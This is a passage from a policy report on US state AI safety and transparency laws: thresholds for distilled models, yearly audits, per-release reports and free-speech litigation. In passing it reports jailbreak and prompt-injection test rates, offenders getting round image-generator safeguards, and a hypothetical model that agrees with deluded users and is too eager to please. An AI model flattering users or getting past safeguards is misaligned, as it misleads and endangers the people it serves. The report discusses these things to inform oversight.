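| Frontier models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, including post-training |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Test results | Developer keeps them | Developer publishes summaries |
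| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's earlier law covered some distilled models but kept their test results private. The law that replaced it makes results public but leaves out most distilled models. Neither would have given the public test results for a cheap distilled model.

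The New York State Senate's first print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (March 2025) required an outside auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year, with access to unredacted documents, and the developer to publish a redacted report. Legislators removed the audit before passing the bill, after concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Some lawyers have nevertheless described the December text as requiring an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists one among the text's main requirements, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) credits the March 2026 amendments with removing it. The first print had also counted distilled models as frontier whatever they cost, so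 legislators had already narrowed that clause before Hochul saw the bill.

### A distilled model that cost $8 million

Heron, the hypothetical flagship model from the discussion of California's law, took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose its developer distils it into a smaller model, Siskin, for $8 million. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour delivers about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, Heron cost about $157 million to train, and Siskin took about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 6% of the threshold.

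Under the December text, Siskin would have been a frontier model if its abilities were similar to Heron's. The developer's protocol would have had to cover it, and the developer could not have released it if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone could have read the protocol, but the developer would have kept Siskin's scores private.

Under the March text, the developer does not have to publish anything about Siskin. A lawyer could argue that Heron's computation counts toward Siskin's total, as some have suggested for California. The argument is weaker in New York because legislators there repealed a clause written for distilled models.

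| An $8 million model | Duties under the December 2025 text? | Duties under the March 2026 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer distils it, and its abilities are similar | Yes | No |
| Heron's developer distils it, but it is clearly weaker | Probably not | No |
| A start-up distils Heron and has spent little else on training | No, because the start-up is not a large developer | No |
| Heron's developer trains it without using a larger model | No | No |

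Opponents made the clause sound broader for start-ups than it was. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill on behalf of open-source developers, told readers that the act bound developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a model distilled from one. The Alliance left out the second condition, $100 million of total spending, which would have exempted almost every small company, so in practice the clause covered cheap models made by rich companies.

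Developers could still have avoided it easily. The text counted only the cost of the "final training run". If $3.5 million of Siskin's budget had paid for Heron to write the training text, the final run would have cost $4.5 million and Siskin would apparently not have been covered. The definition of distillation included only supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so a developer that used Heron to score Siskin's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation.

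"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is also vague. Plover, the invented model that scores 70% on a programming test where the flagship scores 80%, might or might not meet that standard. Developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the state would have had to rely on their word or demand their training records.

### Who asked for the rewrite

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes, complained in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies had not kept to the spirit of their 2023 White House commitments and were releasing models without public safety cards. He thought a legal minimum would counter the "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut".

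Industry groups opposed the bill from the start. Nine signatories, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, sent legislators a joint letter (published by the R Street Institute, 2025). They preferred industry best practices, safety research and enforcement of existing laws against misuse. Five days after the bill passed, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it, partly because it would add to a patchwork of state rules and put liability on developers (Hedger, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills.

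Governor Hochul made the decisive request for changes, which a New York governor can negotiate with legislators after a bill has passed, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. People who had seen her draft told Axios that it replaced the whole bill with text nearly identical to California's SB 53 (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval memo, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

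That is a poor reason for dropping the distillation clause, which specified a technique and a dollar amount. Hochul probably dropped it because she started from California's text, which had nothing like it. Consistency was a better argument for using that text. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it gave companies clearer expectations across state lines. A developer can now count its operations once and get the same answer in both states. But New York also copied California's omissions, and a different rule in a second state could have tested whether covering distilled models was workable.

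Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors restored a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and won a requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle risks. But they failed to keep the test based on spending, which would have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers with little revenue.

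### What the new office can add

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. Large frontier developers must register with the office and pay its costs, and the office will publish a list of them.

The office can make rules to implement the law, and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. Cooley notes that California's agencies have no comparable power. The office could make system cards more useful by, for example, requiring developers to disclose how many attempts an attacker had in a jailbreak test, or to explain why they decided a changed model did not need a new report.

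The office probably can't require a report on Siskin, because the law applies only to frontier models. At most, it could plausibly ask each large developer to list its recent models and the computation used for each, so that it can check which ones the law covers. A company might challenge even that request. Starting in January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislature a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law, such as restoring the distillation clause.

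### The Illinois audit

Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to none in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The act uses the same thresholds as the California and New York laws, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires much the same reports.

The Illinois act's new audit requirement obliges large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that fails to hire an auditor risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

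The auditor must decide whether the company has substantially complied with the act and assess the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. The report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Since the act requires a company to follow its own safety framework, the auditor should check whether the company has kept its promises as well as whether the right documents exist.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. According to Cooley's note on the Illinois law, auditors must have suitable expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. Levi and colleagues include technical knowledge of frontier model safety in that expertise, so an ordinary accounting firm would have to hire specialists.

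These laws do not require a company to test or report on a model below the threshold. A company whose models are all below it needs no audit, however capable they are. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. If Congress or other states copy that approach, they will also exempt models below the threshold.

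### What an auditor could learn about unreported models

An audit can still reveal information about models that have no report, because a competent auditor has to ask which models a company released and how it classified them to decide whether it published every required report. For Siskin, the company might produce a page stating that the model used 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, was distilled from Heron, and required no report. The auditor can check that figure against the company's computing records, which outsiders such as Epoch AI never see.

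Auditors could also check how companies handle changes to existing models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had considered the extra risk. An auditor could ask for the decision, its date and the rule in the framework that justified it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI's staff had adopted the company's preferred reading of the framework's safeguard rule before the release, or only after The Midas Project complained.

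But if Siskin is correctly classified, the auditor would have no duty to ask whether it encourages delusions or can break into a computer network, and could publish a finding of substantial compliance even if Siskin had never had a safety test. Customers might read that finding as a judgement on all the company's products. A simple improvement would be to require the auditor to publish a list of the year's releases, noting which ones the law covered and which others the company had tested anyway.

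Even for covered models, a company with a weak framework can easily pass an audit, and most frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues compared them.

### Other outside checks

Two California bills proposed state oversight of outside checks on AI companies. The 2025 version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped a company defend itself in injury lawsuits. Certification was voluntary and had no 10²⁶-operation threshold, so a developer could have sought it for a model like Siskin. But a company with a poorly behaved cheap model would have had little reason to apply. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. It would not have required any company to hire an auditor.

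In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that provides for outside auditors.

Embedded evaluators could learn far more about unreported models than a yearly auditor. Someone who works inside a company for months can see a cheap model before release, notice that nobody has tested it and ask why. Apollo Research could not have done this in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. The public benefit depends on the terms, especially whether the evaluators can look at any model they choose and publish without the company's approval. If they can examine only the models a company calls frontier, the pledge will have the same gap as the laws. The companies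 can also withdraw a voluntary pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

### Objections to mandatory outside checks

Few people have both the technical skill to examine a frontier developer and no financial tie to one. If Illinois requires more audits than they can do well, companies will buy superficial ones. This shortage is a serious objection to auditing every release, since OpenAI alone released cheaper or specialised models more than a dozen times between April 2025 and November 2026. The objection is much weaker against a yearly audit of each company, because if ten companies qualify, Illinois needs ten audits a year. The audit duty also begins about 18 months after Pritzker signed the act, which gives auditors time to recruit and train people. A sensible expansion would keep the audit at company level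 and let the auditor examine a few unreported models chosen at random.

Independence is harder to secure. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The ban on specified conflicts of interest does not remove that reason. Publication helps somewhat, because critics can compare the report with the company's later record, and the Attorney General gets a copy. The state could go further by choosing the auditors itself and charging the companies. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois already plans to divide the cost of running the act among large developers, so the state will have a way to collect the money.

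Companies can fairly object that auditors would see trade secrets and details that might help an attacker. But auditing compliance requires less sensitive access than testing the model. The auditor mostly needs records, test logs and interviews, and can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. The greater danger is that the company will show too little. If it decides which records are relevant, the auditor may never hear of a model that the company decided the law didn't cover. Access to the records of every large training run would fix this without disclosing any model's parameters.

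Cooley also warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices, and that plaintiffs could use it as evidence. It advises companies to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. The state has good reason to want those gaps exposed, but fear of lawsuits could lead staff to write less down. An auditor who finds no record of why Siskin went untested would have little to report. Illinois could reduce that risk by requiring a company to record its reason whenever it releases a model untested, so that a missing record would itself count as a deviation.

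## A report for every release: what it would show, cost and risk

A law that makes companies record why they released a model untested could also make them publish the reason. The broadest proposal would require a system card with every model release, whatever the model's size, ability or price. It would have covered GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro without anyone having to count training operations or argue about which models are "frontier". However, it would also cover thousands of models that nobody is worried about.

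### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic has proposed something close to a report for every release. The companies its draft rules cover would have to publish a system card whenever they deployed a new model or gave an existing one a substantial new capability. This requirement makes no exception for cheaper models, but it would not have covered changes in behaviour such as the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that a law would stop developers from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful.

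The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that more capable models may earn more money, so delaying a launch for a report costs the company more (CDT, 2025). Companies are therefore more tempted to skip the report as their models improve.

That argument works best for flagships, and child safety provides a better one for other models. An American hotline received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material linked to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, according to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Most AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models, which offenders can fine-tune on their own computers. An image generator can do this harm without being among the world's most capable models. California's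 risk assessments, which concern mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, would not cover this harm, whatever the model's size.

In an article described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Camille François, J. Nathan Matias and coauthors see model cards as a way for AI companies to catch up with industry practice on child-safety transparency. They want transparency to be "a baseline, not a burden".

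Some conservatives want mandatory disclosure for different reasons. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, suggests that Congress could require companies to publish the specifications that describe how their systems should behave, which would reveal design choices more than test results. It wants Americans to know where a company has set the "ideological dial", and thinks the documents would help customers compare models and help courts decide negligence cases.

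Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues against broad mandates. A law that punishes inaccurate or incomplete reports forces a company to pay for careful checking. A large company can spread that work across thousands of lawyers and policy staff, but a start-up may not even have a general counsel, so its engineers do the work instead of building the product. If each state demands a different document, the start-up pays several times. Perault expects this to leave fewer competitors in the market, and he would accept a mandate only if its public benefits clearly outweighed the cost to start-ups. He also thinks many such mandates would violate the constitutional right to free speech. NetChoice had made a similar complaint about differing state rules in New York.

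Yet Perault himself would require a fact sheet with every new base model, one that a developer has trained itself instead of fine-tuning someone else's. The sheet would give the training data's cutoff date, the release date, the languages, the location of the company's headquarters and links to its terms of service. It might also include scores on well-established benchmarks, if start-ups could produce them easily.

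The disagreement is therefore more about what a base model's document should contain than whether every base model needs one. Perault's list has no safety tests, so a bank switching to GPT-4.1 would have learned which languages the model supported but not how easily an attacker could extract a password. His own criteria might allow some safety tests. For example, StrongREJECT, an established jailbreak test that OpenAI adapted for GPT-5, produces a number and does not require the developer to speculate about the future.

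### What existing documents leave out

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) measured how complete the public documentation was for 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. Each model was scored out of 100 points across a list of topics, with 45 points for critical risks and safety evaluations. For each topic, a program searched the web for cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models then rated the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority rating set the score.

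The better-known 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on information that developers supplied. Mamirov and colleagues used only information an outsider could find, and this approach better reflects what customers can learn. The largest gaps were in safety. Each topic below was worth 4 points per model, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each topic.

| Topic | Points lost, out of 200 | Share lost |
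|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucinations | 124 | 62% |
| Child safety evaluations | 116 | 58% |

These scores measure documentation, not safety. A developer that tested thoroughly but published nothing loses as many points as one that never tested. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between the program's results and human readers' judgments. They also refer to 23 topics, although their table lists 36.

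Their ranking of companies also looks doubtful. They put xAI among the leaders, at about 80%, but Campsie and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that Grok 4.6 was the first of xAI's models to come with extensive documentation. The program may have scored short documents too highly. The ranking of topics is more believable, because if the program scored every topic too highly by the same amount, the same ones would still come out as missing most often.

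Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and benchmark results. About 65% had a section on safety evaluation, but it was often superficial. The researchers counted 947 different section names across these cards and five leading developers' documents, including 97 names for sections on how to use the model.

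A model's card may not cover the relevant danger. Kale and colleagues checked the public cards of 14 popular image and video generators for evaluations concerning children, explicit content or abuse material. OpenAI's card for Sora 2 reported all of these. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported none, and Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no card. A law that required a card without specifying its contents would have required Midjourney to publish one but would not have changed Veo 3.1's. The researchers caution that a developer may have safeguards it has not documented.

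Even published results are hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or a setting that controls how random the answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. Only one organisation had published a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where more than one had, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

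Results from different companies are even harder to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 blocked 96% of these attacks when using tools, and Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20%. The two tests used different attacks and scoring methods, so the figures don't show that GPT-5 was five times as vulnerable.

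Comparing one company's models over time can be just as misleading. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures*, a US government report, disclosure is less useful for accountability when left to a company's discretion than when it is standard and regular. A wider duty to publish would make the evidence more comparable only if it standardised at least how companies describe each test.

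### Counting the hours

The GPT-5 system card gives some idea of what a full report can involve. OpenAI used more than 400 outside testers and experts, who worked more than 5,000 hours in total. In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to get help with planning violent attacks. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection and reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable. Microsoft also had more than 70 of its own experts test the model over several weeks, and OpenAI does not say clearly whether its total includes them.

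Some of this work is useful for later models. For one biology test, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used and devised three questions about what had gone wrong in each. Thirteen months later, OpenAI screened GPT-6 Luna with the same test and human standard, without having to repeat that work.

Counting hours is safer than counting dollars, because OpenAI does not say what it paid for these hours, and a virologist's time costs more than that of someone testing for rude answers. Suppose a company releases 20 models or major updates a year. Four are important enough for a full report, which takes 5,000 hours of outside testing, as for GPT-5, and, at a guess, 400 hours of the company's own work. The other 16 get a short report, which takes 60 hours, also a guess, to run existing automated tests, check odd results and write a few pages.

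| What the company publishes | Outside testing | Company's own work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 full reports, nothing for the other 16 | 20,000 | 1,600 | 21,600 |
| 4 full reports and 16 short ones | 20,000 | 2,560 | 22,560 |
| 20 full reports | 100,000 | 8,000 | 108,000 |

Requiring full reports for every release would multiply the work by five. Adding short reports would increase it by 4%, or 960 hours, which is about half of one employee's working year. If each short report took 300 hours, the increase would be 22%, or a year's work for fewer than three employees, which a company that releases 20 models a year can afford.

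The same assumptions support Perault's worry about start-ups, but only for full reports. A company with ten employees has about 18,000 working hours a year. One full report would take 30% of those hours, while two short reports would take less than 1%, or about 3% at the higher estimate. Fear of penalties could add many hours of legal checking, so a law should excuse honest mistakes, as California's ban on misleading statements does.

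These totals leave out the cost of computing, which may be large for some tests. OpenAI simulated more than 50,000 internal programming tasks to find out how often GPT-6 Sol would misbehave. If a law required a simulation of that size for every release, compliance would be expensive even if nobody had to supervise the simulation.

### Would the reports help attackers?

Kale and colleagues support model cards but admit that a card can help offenders find badly protected image generators as well as help schools find well-protected ones. The danger is greatest for the models that a wider duty would newly cover, because small developers' models may have few safeguards and may be downloadable.

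Companies can reduce this danger by publishing how often a model failed without publishing the prompts that made it fail. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna summarizes an internal report, leaving out details useful to attackers. The state laws already allow similar redactions. For a model that the company hosts, a poor jailbreak score may also reveal less than it seems to if the test, like OpenAI's, was run without the public product's filters.

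A downloadable model has no such protection, so its score is a better guide for attackers. However, Kale and colleagues describe offenders as working together to get round safeguards and quickly finding new methods. They can test a model themselves and share what they learn. A school or a small app developer usually cannot, so it gains more from the report than an experienced offender does. A novice offender might still save some time.

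For the worst weaknesses, a company could tell a regulator immediately and publish the details after fixing the problem. That does not work once people have downloaded the model, because the developer can't fix their copies. For downloadable models, the important decision is whether to release them at all. As Kale and colleagues note, disclosure protects children only if release depends on having safeguards, and at present developers can release image models without any. A duty to publish test results would not require developers to add them.

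### Would anyone read them?

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, and VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.5's is 153 pages long. If the company in the example published 20 cards of average length a year, they would total 614,000 words. At 250 words a minute, someone would need 41 hours to read that one company's cards. Readers could easily miss an important warning about a cheap model.

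Four full cards and 16 short reports of 1,500 words each would come to about 147,000 words, or ten hours of reading. A good short report would begin with what had become worse since the previous version, because existing customers most need to know that.

Mamirov and colleagues want developers to publish the main facts both in a document for people and in a standard format that software can read. A buyer could then get a list, in seconds, of every model released that year with no child safety evaluation. Their program cost less than six cents per model, so a regulator could afford to check every report for missing sections. The check wouldn't reliably find false claims, and the researchers concede that companies might write their documents to score well.

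### Would testing turn into form-filling?

A fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, so the test was no longer useful. It had written a harder test and planned to stop publishing results from the old one. If a law had required the old test, companies would have kept reporting high scores that were no longer informative.

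Naming a test can also reward the wrong behaviour. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts its scores for length.

| HealthBench result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer, in characters | 2,313 | 1,760 |
| Score before adjustment | 58.4 | 56.9 |
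| Score after adjustment | 56.5 | 58.3 |

The older model has the better raw score, but the adjustment puts the newer one ahead. A law that required companies to publish the raw score would give them a reason to make their chatbots wordier.

Some tests that a legislature might want are illegal. Developers in the United States can't generate child abuse images to find out whether a model will produce them. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test related but legal requests, while others avoid the subject. Developers couldn't honestly complete a form that required a score for this test, but a description of what they had done instead would be informative.

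Reuel and colleagues make the more practical complaint that filling in forms by hand duplicates work teams have already done for their system cards, and that developers have mostly ignored earlier forms of this kind. Their own system collects information from existing sources and accepts incomplete records. A regulator could likewise accept a company's existing card if it contained the required facts.

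Filling in forms can still do some good. According to Kale and colleagues, having to document safeguards makes developers stop and assess them, and earlier research found that filling in a model card prompted developers to think further about ethics. But a report due on launch day can become a rushed task. Asking for results a company already has puts less pressure on its staff than asking for new tests in the week before launch.

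### A short report for most releases

The replies to these objections suggest a compromise, in which important releases get a full card and the rest get a short report. The developer would not have to run any particular test, but the short report would have to state which tests it ran, which it skipped and why, and which earlier model's results it relied on.

OpenAI's appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added to the GPT-6 Astra card, comes close to this, although it is much longer than most releases would need. It explains why OpenAI did not run the harder biology tests on Luna, puts both models in the same risk categories for biology and hacking as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, and refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards. It is less helpful on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI left Luna out of that section "in line with previous system cards", which cites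 past practice without giving a reason for it. A law should require an explanation that an outsider could dispute.

For Plover, the invented model that costs a fifth of its developer's flagship, the report might look like this.

| Part of the report | Possible entry for Plover |
|---|---|
| Changes | New, cheaper model; same filters and monitoring as the flagship |
| Tests run | Withheld harmful help in 91% of jailbreak conversations, with ten attempts allowed in each and filters off; exploited 4% of recent software flaws |
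| Tests skipped | Laboratory biology study, because Plover scored below the flagship on every screening test |
| Earlier results used | Flagship's March card, for biology only |
| Known problems | Agrees with deluded users more often than the model it replaces; two testers found it too eager to please |
| Information removed | Jailbreak prompts, for security |

The entry on known problems leaves room for doubts like those that testers had about the GPT-4o update, which no score recorded.

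The hardest part is deciding when a developer may rely on an earlier model's results. A smaller model can outperform a larger one on a dangerous task, as happened in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5. OpenAI gave several models simulated computer networks to break into, with 30 attempts at each. Without hints, the main reasoning model solved none of them, but its mini version solved one network twice. With hints, the mini version became the first model to solve a harder one, an imitation online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the smaller model usually worked at greater length. Neither model was close to posing a High risk, but a report that took the larger model's results as an upper limit would have understated what the smaller model could do.

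Relying on an earlier model's results is safer when the developer has run a quick test of the same ability on the new model. It is also safer when those results come from a model the developer tested, rather than from another short report, because small increases in ability could otherwise add up unnoticed over several releases. Results for behaviour, such as jailbreaks and flattery, should come from the new model itself.

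When OpenAI publishes a card for a Pro version, it sensibly runs separate tests where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk. It did this for GPT-5.5 Pro. It also ran the biology tests separately on GPT-5 Pro, because the underlying model was close to the High threshold and extra computation could raise its scores. A short report could apply the same rule to any model near a threshold.

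A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model would need to report even less. Perault argues that it should have to disclose only what it knows, because it cannot vouch for how the original developer trained the model. It does know what it changed and whether it tested the result. If it fine-tuned a model to answer tax questions, it might need only a paragraph to name the original model, describe the new training data and disclose that nobody has repeated the jailbreak tests.

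## Court cases on compelled disclosure

Perault's free-speech objection to compulsory reports rests on the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to silence people and companies or make them speak. A developer that did not want to publish a report on a cheap model could therefore ask a court to block the law as compelled speech. Its chances would depend largely on whether the developer had to state facts or opinions.

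### Three levels of scrutiny

Judges apply one of three tests to laws that compel disclosure. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these tests for legislators.

| Test | What it applies to | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
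| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny and usually uphold them under *Zauderer*, so much of the argument is about which test applies. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts have extended the category to some other statements that inform buyers, such as product warnings, but they disagree about how far it extends.

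In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this, because the state was asking only for an uncontroversial fact about his own services.

The Court narrowed the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required certain pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about services available from the state, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the test because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies can now argue that courts should apply a stricter test to a required disclosure, even an accurate and factual one, if its subject is controversial.

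Lower courts have not settled what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiation guidelines, because it did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about the dangers of AI, so a law requiring developers to label a model dangerous would be easier to challenge than one requiring them to publish its jailbreak score.

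### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

In 2022, California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General a report on their content moderation twice a year. The report had to include any definitions the company had of categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, its policies on each category, and the number of posts that had been flagged and acted on. Companies could face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

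X Corp., which owns the social media platform X, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking a law while a case continues. A court can grant one only if it finds that the challenger is likely to win, and that finding is not a final ruling. The trial judge denied the request, applying *Zauderer* on the reasoning that the law only required companies to report policies they already had.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith accepted that a company's existing terms and policies may be commercial speech, but distinguished them from its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. He reasoned that a company reporting whether and how it defined hate speech had to reveal its view of a fiercely disputed subject, in categories chosen by the state. Calling the law a transparency measure did not change this, because a law can require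 transparency about protected opinions.

The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reporting requirement could survive it. Smith suggested that the state could inform consumers by requiring less disclosure, for example by asking whether a company moderated a category of content without making it publish a definition, but he did not guarantee that such a law would be constitutional.

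The ruling covered only the parts of the report tied to the listed categories. X Corp. had not appealed the requirement to post its terms of service, and the judges did not decide whether the state could require companies to describe how they enforce those terms. But the blocked parts included counts of posts, so a disclosure can be blocked even if it is numerical. A law that required a score for "misinformation" or "political bias" would have a similar problem. A score for how often a model gives bomb-making instructions would not require the developer to take a position on anything so disputed.

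The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result a month earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. According to AEI, a think tank critical of such laws, that decision blocked California from making online platforms write detailed reports on the risk of exposing children to "harmful" but lawful speech. A court might see a required report on an AI model's risks as similar.

### xAI and the training data law

Since 1 January 2026, another Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no compute threshold, so it covers small models as well as flagships. In that respect, it comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a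 report for every release.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law three days before it took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three claims: that the law compels speech and discriminates against xAI's viewpoint, that it destroys the value of trade secrets, and that it is too vague. xAI's complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

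Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the training data summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know, for instance, whether a model had learned from certain medical data. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to expose bias and influence what its models say, but the judge found nothing in the law's wording to support this.

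He then chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, although he was inclined to regard the required statements as factual and uncontroversial. The Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He found it hard to believe that no customer could use the summaries, but left open whether later evidence might show that the summaries had little value or that the law required too much. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

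The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. The judge thought "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but it was followed by a list of required contents, and xAI had easily used "dataset", a word it called unclear, in its own complaint. A law on safety reports could guard against the same objection by listing the facts companies must report instead of requiring "appropriate safety information".

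xAI appealed, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Swift (2026) describes it as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. xAI compares the required information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to a list of ingredients.

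The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force.

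### Emissions figures and climate risks

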